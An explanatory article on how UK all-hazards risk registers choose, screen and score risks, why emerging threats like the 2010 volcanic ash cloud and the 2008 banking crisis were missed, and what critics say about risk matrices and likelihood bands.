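# How all-hazards risk registers choose which risks to include, and why they miss emerging threats

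## What a risk register is and how a hazard gets onto one

A risk register is a maintained list of things that could go wrong. Each entry has scores for how likely the event is and how much harm it would do, and usually the name of the body that has to deal with it. National governments keep registers of the emergencies they plan for, such as floods, heatwaves, power cuts, pandemics and armed attacks.

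PRIO's *National Risk Assessments*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, dates the practice to the early 2000s. European governments were then widening security policy from military defence to include civil protection, and they began to assess in one document the dangers that police, disaster agencies and industrial regulators had handled separately. The OECD's *National Risk Assessments* (2018) compared practice in twenty member countries. Britain has published a register since 2008, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made the government's internal method papers public, so outsiders can follow the procedure behind the register in some detail.

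### Hazards, threats and risks

Emergency planners distinguish between terms that are nearly interchangeable in ordinary English. A hazard is a possible source of harm, and OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, defines it in almost exactly those words. Officials who deal with emergencies often use the term more narrowly. The UK government's *Local Responder Risk assessment duty*, guidance for bodies such as the emergency services, reserves "hazard" for non-malicious events and "threat" for malicious attacks. Under this usage, a strike by tanker drivers is a hazard and a bomb at the fuel depot is a threat.

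A risk is a harmful event together with its likelihood and impact. An asteroid is a hazard wherever it is, and the risk is the chance that one hits a populated area within a stated period, combined with the damage it would do.

An all-hazards assessment covers natural, accidental and malicious dangers together (here "hazard" has its wide sense again, which is confusing but standard). Combining them is practical. A large flood and a chemical attack would both drive many people from their homes, as the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2013) notes, and the same shelters will serve for both.

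Planners also classify risks as acute or chronic. An acute risk is a discrete, time-bound event that needs an emergency response, such as a major fire. A chronic risk is a continuous challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life over years. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives climate change, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence as examples. An emerging risk is a new one, or a familiar one in new conditions, for which past data are a poor guide. Emerging risks can be acute or chronic; a virus nobody has seen before, for example, is both emerging and acute.

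### From candidate to plan

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of the other British departments, begins by asking each department to identify serious risks in its own policy area, according to its witness statement to the inquiry (Cabinet Office, 2023). In a method paper from about 2016, which the inquiry later released, the Cabinet Office (2024) asked for a written rationale for each new risk, with references to original sources. The evidence could be a lesson from an emergency or an exercise, new research or data, or a change in the country's exposure, such as an attacker gaining a new capability.

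Officials then screen the candidates. Under the 2016 rules a hazard needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. A threat needed credible intelligence that somebody had both the intent and the capability to carry it out. Either had to be serious enough to challenge central government. A later method paper from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's files, apparently for the 2019 edition, puts the floor at 1 in 100,000 over the next year. That is the same floor, since five years at 1 in 100,000 make 1 in 20,000. (In one place the paper gives the figure as 0.00001%. The right percentage is 0.001%, a hundred times larger.)

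Screening also removes near-duplicates. A steering group of officials asks whether a proposed scenario has consequences that no existing entry captures, or is much more likely than entries with similar consequences. The 2016 rules therefore called for a single entry for an explosive attack on a crowded place, rather than separate entries for shopping centres and streets. Candidates that fail screening go onto a reserve list to be reconsidered. In 2013 the main list had about 80 types of event and the reserve list about 40.

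Each surviving risk gets a risk owner, the department or agency that writes and scores one main scenario for it. This scenario, called the reasonable worst case, is the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. It is a planning tool, not a forecast. An example in the 2016 paper is flooding of up to 360,000 properties for up to 14 days. The scenario has to be general enough to cover variants but specific enough to score, so "terrorism" is too broad and a particular explosive at a particular site is too narrow. Each scenario also covers only a single event. Owners note that a storm makes floods more likely, or that a cold spell makes a fuel shortage worse, but they do not score the combination.

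The owner scores the scenario and planners prepare for it, so a hazard can rank near the top of a register and still occur in a form nobody prepared for.

Risk owners score the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The Cabinet Office combines these into one score. In 2013 the overall score was the mean of five marks, so a risk that was severe in some respects was pulled down by those in which it was harmless. The same problem had arisen in 2009, when the method gave pandemic influenza a 4, with zeros for communications, evacuation and the environment. Officials raised it to 5 by hand because its other effects were off the scale. In the 2026 edition, the most severe consequences largely determine the score.

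The Cabinet Office plots each risk on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact, so that ministers and planners can compare a drought with a cyber attack. Ministers agree the full assessment, which is classified. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version and has 95 entries, counting variants of the same risk separately.

Planning then starts from consequences. Officials take one consequence, such as mass fatalities or a loss of transport, find the listed risk that produces the most severe version of it, and give the scale of that version to emergency services and local planners as an assumption to prepare for. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* says that no assessment will ever identify every possible risk. When people complain that a danger is missing, the government answers that generic capabilities will serve whatever the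 cause. This answer works well for an unlisted event that hurts people in familiar ways. It is much weaker for an event that has a different kind of effect from any listed risk, or a larger one, because the planning figures all come from the listed scenarios.

### What the likelihood scores mean

The 2026 register scores likelihood from 1 to 5, based on the chance that the worst-case scenario happens at least once in a set period. The period is five years for non-malicious risks and two for malicious ones, since malicious threats change faster. If an event has the same chance *a* every year, independently of other years, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. Solving for *a* gives the yearly chances in the last two columns.

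| Score | Chance over the period | Yearly chance, non-malicious (five years) | Yearly chance, malicious (two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | below 1 in 2,500 | below 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 98 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 40 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 98 to 1 in 18 | 1 in 40 to 1 in 7.5 |
| 5 | over 25% | above 1 in 18 | above 1 in 7.5 |

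A flood with a 1% chance each year, the "hundred-year flood", has a 1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9% chance over five years, which is just within band 3. An accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 500 has a five-year chance of 1 − 0.998^5, or just under 1%, which puts it in band 2. At 1 in 5,000 a year, the five-year chance is 0.1%, which is band 1.

Because officials assess accidents over five years and attacks over two, an event with a 2% yearly chance scores 4 if it is an accident (9.6% over the period) and 3 if it is an attack (4%). The yearly figures for attacks come from judgement, because nobody has a long run of comparable attacks to count. Officials judge the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert that judgement into a percentage, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains.

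Each band boundary is five times the one below it, but band 1 has no lower boundary. An event with a 1 in 600 chance over the five years (0.17%) gets the same score as an event with a chance of one in a billion. Even if officials still screen out everything below the old floor of 1 in 20,000, band 1 covers a fortyfold range. The 2013 matrix divided low likelihoods more finely, with one column for chances between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000 and another for chances between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. An owner today could overstate the likelihood of a very rare disaster tenfold without changing its band.

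### Where a danger drops out

The simplest reason a danger stays off a register is that nobody proposes it. Departments look for risks in their own policy areas, and although they consult outside experts, they choose whom to ask and about what. A danger that falls outside every department's area has no obvious department to propose it.

A proposed hazard can also be left off because it fails a threshold. The most obvious threshold is the minimum probability, but the later method paper also lists "not enough evidence to be able to assess it" among the reasons for leaving a risk under review. This affects emerging risks most, because they have little evidence almost by definition. The rule for threats has a similar effect, since an attack fails the capability test until somebody is able to carry it out.

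Another gap is that a hazard without an owner gets no scenario and no score. Under the 2016 assessment, which the inquiry also released, the Cabinet Office's own emergencies secretariat would act as temporary owner "where the lead is unclear" (Cabinet Office, 2024). But owners are also responsible for spotting new risks, so there may be no one to notice that a hazard needs an owner.

The time horizon also affects which risks get onto a register. In 2013 the Cabinet Office left out risks likely to materialise only in the longer term, while a separate security assessment looked 20 years ahead. When officials merged the two in 2019, the combined document looked only two years ahead. The 2022 assessment returned to five years, but only for non-malicious risks. A short horizon matters little for floods, because their yearly chance changes slowly. They score lower but stay on the list. But a danger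 that is negligible now and grows over a decade can be left out of each assessment until it is close.

Finally, officials may class the danger as chronic. They removed chronic risks from the main assessment in 2022 to keep it usable for people who run emergency responses. The label does not depend on a risk's size. Resistance to antimicrobial drugs, which the Cabinet Office estimates kills 7,600 people a year in Britain, was removed too. The 2023 register still described four chronic risks as examples, including climate change, but did not score them. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) now covers 26 of them, and since then risk owners have had to show how chronic risks contribute to acute events. Chronic risks are still left off the matrix, so readers cannot compare them there with a pandemic or a power cut.

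### Four kinds of miss

Disasters that catch governments unprepared were often on the risk register, even though people tend to say they weren't. Four different failures can leave a government unprepared, and they need different fixes.

- Never considered. Britain's register gained an entry for "digital resilience failure" only after the global IT outage of July 2024. This looks like a case, though outsiders can rarely be sure, because governments publish little about what they discussed and dropped.
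- Considered and screened out. In 2013 officials looked at major earthquakes in Britain, asteroid strikes on populated areas and severe plant disease, and excluded all of them. That may well have been sensible. It becomes a miss if one of them happens.
- Listed with the wrong scenario. The 2016 entry for emerging infectious diseases described cases among returning travellers, their close contacts and hospital staff, and called sustained wider spread unlikely; Covid-19 spread through the whole population.
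- Listed correctly but not acted on. The 2019 assessment urged ministers to stockpile protective equipment and plan for contact tracing, the New Statesman (2020) reported after a leak. According to RUSI's *Pandemic Preparedness in UK National Security Documents*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, Britain's real capabilities fell short all the same.

Covid-19 appears twice because a government can write a poor scenario for one entry and neglect good advice attached to another, and the same virus can expose both. Some kinds of failure are also harder to establish than others. Anyone can check a published scenario against events, but showing that nobody considered a danger means proving a negative from files that are mostly closed.

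## The UK National Risk Register

The National Risk Register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document that ministers, departments and local emergency planners work from. Outsiders can judge how the government chooses risks only to the extent that the public version reflects the classified one, which it does more closely now than at first.

### From 2008 to 2026

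The government promised a public register in its first National Security Strategy and published it in August 2008. According to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Main Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012), the first edition drew on that year's classified assessment, and the 2012 edition on the 2011 assessment. The first edition had no entry for a financial crisis when it was published, a month before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

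A risk may be on the classified list for a year before it appears in the public version. The date of a public entry is therefore only the latest date by which officials had accepted the risk, and it can make them seem slower to react to events than they were.

In the 2023 edition, the government began basing the register directly on the classified assessment. Civil Service World's *Climate change dropped from government risk register* reported that the government also released more risk information than ever before. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, said in a UK government statement that officials had withheld information only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality.

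Officials used to redo the whole assessment about every two years, but they now revise individual risks whenever the evidence changes. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), published that January, was the first public edition produced this way. The next followed in July 2026.

### Who proposes, who scores and who checks

The department that owns a risk, called the "lead government department", also leads the planning and the response. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the wider resilience programme, describes this as the way to put the people with the most expertise and the right powers in charge.

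The Cabinet Office's 2023 edition of the register includes a risk if it would have a substantial impact at national level. Risks that fail this test can still appear on the registers kept by England's 38 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers. For example, planners in West Mercia prepare for unstable ground around the Ironbridge gorge, and those in Cumbria prepare for interruptions to rural fuel deliveries.

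Owners score each scenario on seven impact dimensions, which are broader than their names suggest. Human welfare includes mental illness and the need for shelter as well as deaths and injuries. Behavioural impact includes public outrage, economic damage includes lost working hours, and the international dimension includes what the Cabinet Office calls Britain's ability to "project soft power". Owners mainly count harm inside Britain, even when the event happens abroad. The 2026 list includes a nuclear miscalculation that involves neither Britain nor its allies, and its ranking depends mainly on the harm it would cause in Britain.

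Panels of specialists from industry, charities, universities and government, each with an independent chair, then review the work. In the 2022 assessment, some panels covered a theme, such as cyber attacks, and others covered one kind of impact across many risks. Their job was to supply missing information, point out uncertainty, reconcile inconsistent scores, improve the descriptions and note long-term trends. It did not include proposing risks that no department had put forward.

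Politicians sometimes press for a risk to be added to the register. *Calling for changes to the national risk register* (Berry, 2026) contains a letter from four MPs to two committee chairs and the minister responsible. The MPs wanted the register to cover the risks of Britain's lack of digital sovereignty, meaning control over the digital services the country depends on. The edition published three months later has two new entries on data infrastructure but none called digital sovereignty.

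Former officials still defend departmental ownership of risks. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026 that departments hold the statutory powers and that a government with several centres can handle several crises at once (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff in the Cabinet Office, agreed but said that departments could not "mark their own homework". He added that when one department owns a risk, the others may stop worrying about its knock-on effects on them.

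McGuinness gives good reasons for letting departments run the response, but they are much weaker reasons for letting departments decide which risks belong on the list. The environment ministry needs its legal powers to deal with a flood, but a danger can be identified without them. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, gave the same committee an example of a warning that had no department to act on it. MI5, the security service, had told the Prime Minister that terrorism was likely to increase, and nothing happened, partly because the government had no easy machinery for dealing with it.

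The UK government reported in its reply to the Covid-19 Inquiry that the Cabinet Office now has its own operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with thresholds for taking over the response from the lead department. But a risk gets such a plan only after officials have listed it and scored it as catastrophic.

### What stays unpublished

The minister who presented the 2026 edition told Parliament that it summarised all but the most sensitive risks (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2026). The UK government's guide to that edition divides its 95 entries into 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, variants that need their own planning, such as river flooding as opposed to coastal flooding.

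The risk matrix in the guide has 73 positions, for 65 numbered risks and 8 lettered variants, so 22 of the 95 risks have no position of their own. Some of these are acts of war that the register describes in a separate chapter, such as a conventional attack on the British mainland. Others are probably sensitive risks that officials have merged. In the 2023 edition, they grouped such risks by theme and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores.

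Averaging hides the cases a planner most needs to see. Suppose a group contains one attack with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1, and two attacks with an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 4. The average is 3 on both scales, a profile that none of the three attacks resembles. Averaging is an odd way to treat scenarios that are each supposed to be a reasonable worst case.

Secrecy also hinders planning outside government. A member of the Lords committee said energy companies had complained in evidence that they saw too little of the classified threat information to plan long-term investment properly. The public register is meant to help such firms, but many do not use it. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from a professional body for business-continuity managers, found that just over 40% of organisations consult country or industry risk registers when they look for new threats.

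### The ash cloud of April 2010

In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed most of British airspace for about six days. The second edition of the register, published that year, had no entry for volcanic eruptions. The 2012 edition added one for an explosive, ash-rich eruption like the one in 2010, and another for a slower, gas-rich eruption closer to that of Laki in 1783, which sent a sulphurous haze over Europe. Officials therefore looked beyond the latest emergency when they chose the new entries.

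The Cabinet Office's note on the 2012 changes does not explain why volcanic ash was missing earlier. Low probability is an unlikely reason. Iceland has an eruption every few years on average, though most send no ash over Britain. Even if ash thick enough to close airspace arrived only once in a thousand years, the chance over five years would be about 0.5%, a hundred times the minimum of 1 in 20,000 in the 2016 rules. The officials who screened risks before 2010 may have used a different minimum, but it would have had to be much higher to exclude ash.

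The impact score may be the better explanation. The ash did little direct harm in Britain. It stopped flights because safety rules required aircraft to avoid ash at any concentration, and regulators ended the shutdown within a week by setting a concentration at which aircraft could fly. An official who thought of an Icelandic eruption only as a geological event would have seen little threat to Britain. Seeing the danger meant considering the volcano, the wind and the aviation rule together, and no single department is responsible for all three. This is a guess based on how the disruption happened, and the failure could equally have been that nobody raised the subject.

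The Commons Science and Technology Committee used the ash cloud as one of its cases in a 2011 report on scientific advice in emergencies. It concluded that the government tended to seek scientific advice after an emergency had begun rather than from the start of planning. This mattered for the register because volcanologists were best placed to propose adding the risk.

The Cabinet Office also added severe space weather, the solar storms that can damage power grids and satellites, to the 2012 edition without citing a recent emergency as the reason. But it added new categories for social disruption and industrial action partly because of "recent events", which presumably included the English riots of August 2011.

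### What the 2026 edition added

The government says that it added seven risks in July 2026 and removed one, which matches the rise from 89 risks in the previous edition to 95. The guide names the additions, and for two of them it cites an event that had already happened.

| Addition | Event the government cites | Followed or anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Digital resilience failure | Global IT outage, July 2024 | Followed |
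| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Reported attacks on the water sector | Followed |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | None | Anticipated, as far as the guide shows |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | None | Anticipated, as far as the guide shows |
| Interference in the democratic process | None | Probably followed events elsewhere |
| Disruption to the criminal justice system | None, only "system-wide pressures" | Followed a trend |
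| Accidental damage to the gas transmission network | None | Anticipated, as far as the guide shows |

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the press release for the launch, also gives a total of seven but includes a cyber attack on police systems, which the guide does not mention. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the attack as a separate new scenario, which would make eight. Officials may have counted two of the eight as one, or one may be a reworked older entry.

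Digital resilience failure is the clearest case of a risk that entered the list because it had happened. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, which had much the same effect as a large cyber attack although nobody had attacked anything. The foreword to the UK government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025) already mentioned the outage as a lesson. The public entry came 18 months after that, under a process meant to let officials update risks as often as they need to. (The classified entry may be older.)

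One event has given the risk owner little evidence for scoring the risk. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to above 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic, ranges that each span three of the scale's five bands. The scenarios for attacks on data centres and water companies have narrower scores, with a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, which allows for up to 200 deaths. In the water scenario, an attacker gets into a company's control systems and plants destructive software, and the company takes months to recover.

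The five additions without a cited event are weaker evidence of foresight than they look. The entry on democratic interference covers intimidation of candidates, attacks on election systems, and the theft and leaking of a party's private information, all of which had happened in other countries well before 2026. The government announced the entry a week after it announced tougher checks on company donations, so a change of policy may explain the timing better than a new warning does. The entry on damage to the gas network is more likely to show foresight, because the guide describes the damage as a sudden strain that could happen, not one that already has.

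Officials also changed some existing entries, and analysis played a larger role in these changes. They raised the impact score for a failure of the drinking-water supply to 5 after finding that the effects on essential services would be much worse than they had thought, and they cited no new disaster. For the national power cut, they used lessons from the 2025 outage in Spain and Portugal.

The deleted risk was the disruption of Russian gas supplies. The government removed it for the sensible reason that Britain now depends much less on Russian gas, but the timing was awkward. War in the Middle East had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil and gas travels, and energy prices were rising. In June the MP Polly Billington had asked a minister where that crisis sat on the register (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). The 2026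 list still has a general entry for gas shortages, whatever their origin, which is more durable than a scenario tied to one supplier. But a long rise in prices is a different problem from a shortage, and no single emergency response would deal with it.

The register does well on more familiar emergencies. According to the Cabinet Office's progress report, in the year to July 2026 the government dealt with drought, heatwaves, three damaging storms, two terrorist attacks and an outbreak of hantavirus on a ship. These are all the kind of event the register is meant to cover.

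### How officials sort acute from chronic risks

Officials sort risks into acute and chronic mainly by the kind of response they need. Acute risks, such as a wildfire or a biological attack, call for an emergency operation, while chronic risks call for changes to strategy, policy or day-to-day operations. Chronic risks "generally, but not always" develop over a longer time, according to the Cabinet Office's 2023 method.

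Serious and organised crime, for example, was in the 2020 register. Officials redefined it as chronic and removed it from the next edition, although they estimated that it cost Britain at least £37 billion a year. The crime had not changed, but because it is continuous, emergency managers have no specific event to respond to.

In July 2025 the UK government published the Chronic Risks Analysis, which it describes as its first assessment made specifically for medium- and long-term risks. The analysis groups 26 risks into seven themes, including security, technology, the environment and the economy. It has its own method and does not replace the register, which government guidance still calls the principal risk assessment.

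Ministers defend the division by pointing to the links between the lists. In October 2025 an MP asked how the government had considered climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly and is hard to restore. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register covers discrete emergencies likely within two to five years, and that officials consider how longer trends change the likelihood and impact of these emergencies (Parallel Parliament, *Climate Change*, 2025).

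Listing chronic and acute risks separately works for a trend that makes familiar emergencies worse. Officials can raise their estimate of the likelihood of a heatwave as the climate warms. A climate tipping point is harder to place. It may be abrupt, but it probably won't happen within five years, so it falls outside the register's horizon. It also doesn't cause the slow erosion that officials have in mind when they call a risk chronic. Climate change can therefore be on the chronic list and flooding on the acute list, while neither list has a scenario for the abrupt change itself.

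As soon as the 2023 register appeared, Robert Hall, who has written a book on resilience, objected that it left out chronic risks, in an article published by Rowe in *UK risk register digest*. Hall also thought the register contained too little about cascading failures, in which one breakdown sets off others.

### Criticisms of the method

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the method behind the 2019 assessment. The Academy interviewed risk owners in industry and government, compiled 17 case studies, and published them with the lessons it drew as *Building resilience*.

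The Academy wanted planners to pay less attention to likelihood and more to impact and the country's ability to cope. It recommended using several scenarios for a risk when one would not show the range of possible outcomes, and holding exercises where risk owners work out together how one failure leads to another. It also described ways to consider unexpected events, such as "red teaming", in which a group plays an opponent and looks for weaknesses. It argued that officials should review each risk as often as its nature requires, rather than reviewing all risks at the same fixed interval.

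The Academy says that officials adopted many of its recommendations for the next assessment, completed in 2022. The switch to continuous updating, announced in January 2025, is also close to what the Academy asked for. The government has followed the Academy's advice on likelihood less fully, and likelihood is still one axis of the risk matrix.

In a December 2021 report on extreme risks, a House of Lords committee called the system too secretive and too centralised, and said officials should publish risk information unless they had a reason not to. The 2023 edition adopted a similar "transparent by default" approach, but its exceptions still allow officials to merge or omit entries on the risk matrix.

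#### What a risk matrix distorts

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, made the best-known case against risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Part of the problem is that a matrix loses detail. Most of the British likelihood bands span a fivefold range. If an impact band does too, two risks in the same cell can differ 25-fold in expected harm (likelihood multiplied by damage).

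Using bands can also put one risk above another that has a higher expected number of deaths. For example, an accident that would kill 45 people and has a 5.1% chance of happening over five years has an expected toll of 2.3 deaths. One that would kill 190 people and has a 4.9% chance has an expected toll of 9.3. If both fall within the same impact band, the first ranks higher because its likelihood is just over the 5% line.

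Cox found a worse problem when severe events are rarer than mild ones, as is usual with floods and industrial accidents. In the simplest matrix, likelihood *p* and impact *c* both run from 0 to 1 and are divided into "low" and "high" at 0.5. In this example, *p* = 0.75 − *c* for every risk, so likelihood falls as impact rises.

- A risk with *p* = 0.375 and *c* = 0.375 is low on both scales. Its expected harm is 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.14.
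- A risk with *p* = 0.65 and *c* = 0.1 is high on likelihood. Its expected harm is 0.065.
- A risk with *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.65 is high on impact. Its expected harm is also 0.065.

Along the whole line, every risk in the low–low cell has an expected harm above 0.125, and every risk in the other two cells has less. Anyone who used this matrix to set priorities would get them backwards, and would do better to choose at random. Real risks do not line up this neatly, so Cox's example shows that a matrix can mislead, but not how often the British one does.

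For extreme events, the top impact band is probably the more serious problem because it has no upper limit. In the 2026 edition, a long failure of the water supply and a pandemic in which half the population falls ill both score 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so they share a cell. A minister cannot tell from their positions which could kill more people, or by how much, and an event a thousand times worse than either would also score 5 for impact.

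#### Judgement presented as measurement

Other critics doubt that the scores measure what they appear to measure. David Blagden, a scholar of international security, wrote in 2018 of the "flawed promise" of the British assessment. Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty, in *National Risk Registers* (2012), criticised such documents for "security scientism", which presents political choices about danger as scientific findings. They also thought that listing every kind of threat encourages the public to see insecurity as permanent.

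The scores for deliberate attacks are the best evidence for this complaint. They rest on judgement, yet they share a matrix with flood scores that may rest on decades of river measurements. Unlike floods, attackers can also react to the government's precautions. If the government guards one target well because it scored high, an attacker may choose another that scored low. The British method partly meets the objection by giving each score a confidence rating and showing uncertainty as lines on the matrix, but this can do little to account for attackers who adapt.

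The government generally answers that the register is a planning tool for professionals and, as the Cabinet Office put it in July 2026, "not intended to be a prediction of future events". On this view, ranking two risks in the wrong order on the matrix does little harm, because planners start from consequences and do not work down the list.

This is a fair reply to Cox, as long as people do use the register that way. It is less convincing about likelihood, because saying that something has a 5–25% chance of happening within five years is a probabilistic prediction, which can be checked. If officials gave that score to 40 non-malicious risks, and scored them well, they should expect between two and ten to happen in five years. Many more would mean that the scores were too low, and none would suggest that they were too high.

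The reply also does not apply to risks that the register omits. Before 2012 the public register had no ash cloud scenario, and so no estimate of how long airports might stay closed.

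## What general risk lists said before the 2008 financial crisis

Two general risk lists came out shortly before the 2008 financial crisis. The first British register had no financial entry. The other list came from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders. It was published in January 2007, 20 months before Lehman Brothers failed, and included a collapse in asset prices. The Forum did better, although its entry described a milder event than the one that followed.

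### The first British register

The Cabinet Office gives the register's publication date as 17 July 2008, while news reports, such as CIDRAP News' *Britain ranks flu pandemic among top threats* (2008), give 8 August. Britain was already in a banking crisis by either date. Depositors had queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, in September 2007, and the government had nationalised it in February 2008.

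The main chart in the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2008) covers floods, severe weather, human and animal disease, industrial and transport accidents, and several kinds of attack. Pandemic influenza has the highest impact, with up to 750,000 deaths. The chart has nothing on banks or markets. A review at the time in StrategicRISK, a trade magazine for corporate risk managers, listed "systemic financial shocks" among the areas that officials had overlooked, and pointed out that Northern Rock had needed a response from central government almost immediately.

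The register's legal basis does not explain the gap. A passage quoted by Schneier (2008) in *UK National Risk Register* says the register was meant to cover emergencies as defined in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. That definition includes events that seriously harm people by disrupting the supply of money, so a run on a large bank could easily qualify.

The Cabinet Office said it had left out some risks classified for national security reasons and some examples that might prejudice court cases. It may have kept a banking scenario secret because publishing it could frighten depositors, but a simpler explanation for the omission is who was responsible for banking risk.

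The Treasury was the department best placed to propose a financial risk. In 2008 it shared responsibility for financial stability with the Bank of England, which published its own reports on the subject, and the Financial Services Authority, which then regulated banks. The Cabinet Office was collecting risks for a document meant mainly to guide planning by government and the emergency services. The ash cloud may have been missed because it fell between the responsibilities of several departments, whereas three bodies were responsible for financial stability, and each could reasonably assume that the subject was being dealt with.

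The Treasury was also poorly placed to warn of the crisis. The BBC's *Is the Treasury prepared for the next crash?* (2015) reports that the Treasury was short of officials with relevant expertise in 2007, and that years of prosperity had led it, like banks and regulators elsewhere, to believe that a full-blown banking crisis was among the least likely risks.

Even if the Treasury had proposed a banking crisis, averaging the impact marks might have given it a low score. In 2013 the overall score was the average of five marks, for deaths, injuries, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact. A crash with the maximum 5 for economic harm and zeros elsewhere would have scored 1 overall. Adding a 3 each for social disruption and psychological impact would have raised that only to 11 ÷ 5 = 2.2. The method in use in 2008 may have differed in detail, but officials met the same problem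 with pandemic flu in 2009.

### The dispute of 2015

Seven years after the 2008 crisis, the UK's public risk register still did not include a financial crisis. The UK Parliament's *Treasury has not learned a key lesson of 2007 crash* (2015) summarises a report by the Commons Public Administration Select Committee. The Treasury had acknowledged to the committee that Britain was still exposed to a global economic shock, possibly as large as the one of 2007–08, so the committee was surprised to find financial and economic risks missing from the register. It called the Treasury's preparedness an "urgent gap".

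The committee mainly argued that, because no common list included finance, the government did not consider a financial crisis alongside risks such as pandemic flu, and the Treasury, the Bank and the regulator each handled only part of the problem. It wanted the Cabinet Office to add systemic financial risks to the register, and the three financial bodies to rehearse crises together, including ones that start outside finance. Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the committee, warned that banks once thought too big to fail might prove "too big to save", because the government had used up so much of its capacity to borrow.

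According to the BBC, the Treasury replied that the MPs had taken "no account of the relevant facts" and that the National Security Risk Assessment included financial and market risks. It also pointed to its reform of bank regulation and to a war game in which the Chancellor and the Governor of the Bank of England had rehearsed a global financial collapse with their American counterparts.

In 2015 the National Security Risk Assessment was still separate from the civil emergencies assessment that the public register was based on. If the Treasury's account is accurate, the committee was right about the register but wrong to infer that nobody in government compared financial risks with others.

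The reply does not refute the committee's practical point, though. Emergency planners took their working figures from the civil emergencies assessment. They would not have learned from a financial entry in the other document what to expect if cash machines stopped working, or who would be in charge if a pandemic and a market panic happened together. Both happened in March 2020, when investors sold even government bonds to raise cash as Covid-19 spread, and central banks had to intervene.

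Outsiders also could not check the Treasury's claim. A classified entry might have been a detailed scenario of failing banks or a single line about market volatility, which would have been much less useful.

### Financial risks in the 2026 register

Recent registers do cover finance, mostly as a service that could stop working. Treasury minister Lucy Rigby told Parliament that the Treasury is the lead department for "Disruption to Financial Services" (Rigby (2025), in *Treasury*). Siân Berry (2026) and three other MPs noted in a letter on digital sovereignty that the edition then in force listed state attacks on financial payment systems. Such attacks should still be in the current edition, since the only risk officials removed in July 2026 was Russian gas. They added no financial risks that month, though one of the new risks, data-centre failure, could affect banks.

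An older entry, the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* on a British retail bank, shows the kind of harm officials have in mind. An attacker could stop customers from depositing money, saving it, or getting credit and mortgages. The entry describes some retail banks as critical national infrastructure.

The current register therefore appears to have no entry for an ordinary banking crisis, in which banks lose money or funding and their failures spread. A cyber attack can stop a solvent bank from making payments for days. Northern Rock got into trouble because it relied on borrowing in financial markets and could no longer do so, and restoring a computer system would not have helped. A planner who prepared for a cyber attack would have useful arrangements for customers without access to cash, but no plan for deciding whether to guarantee deposits or which banks to rescue.

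There is a reasonable case for leaving those decisions to specialists, because the Bank of England has data and legal powers that emergency planners lack, and local councils can do little about a bank's balance sheet. The case is weaker for consequences such as unpaid wages, failed suppliers and public anger, because the departments and councils that use the register would have to deal with them.

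### How the Forum chose and scored its risks

The World Economic Forum produced *Global Risks 2007* (2007) through its Global Risk Network, which it ran with Citigroup, the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan, the reinsurer Swiss Re and a research centre at the Wharton business school. About 70 people attended the four workshops in 2006 that contributed to the report. They included insurers, bankers, climate scientists, intelligence analysts and academic economists.

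The network chose 23 "core" risks: five economic, five environmental, seven geopolitical, four societal and two technological. To qualify, a risk had to be systemic, meaning that its effects threatened the wider system and were hard to contain. This test was much looser than the British one, since a risk needed neither a department to own it nor a minimum probability. The Forum added war and failing states to the list in 2007 even though it considered them hard to measure.

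Financial firms took part, which probably helped get financial risks onto the list. Their involvement may also explain why changes in liability law, a concern for insurers, appeared beside war and pandemics.

The experts then placed each risk in one of five likelihood bands, from below 1% to above 20%, over ten years. They used actuarial data where they had enough, but for most risks they relied on opinion. They scored severity by economic loss, from $2 billion to more than $1 trillion, and also scored 16 of the risks by deaths. They used a separate "barometer" to record whether they thought each risk was growing. They judged that none of the 23 had improved since the previous year, so the barometer gave readers little help in deciding which risks to prioritize.

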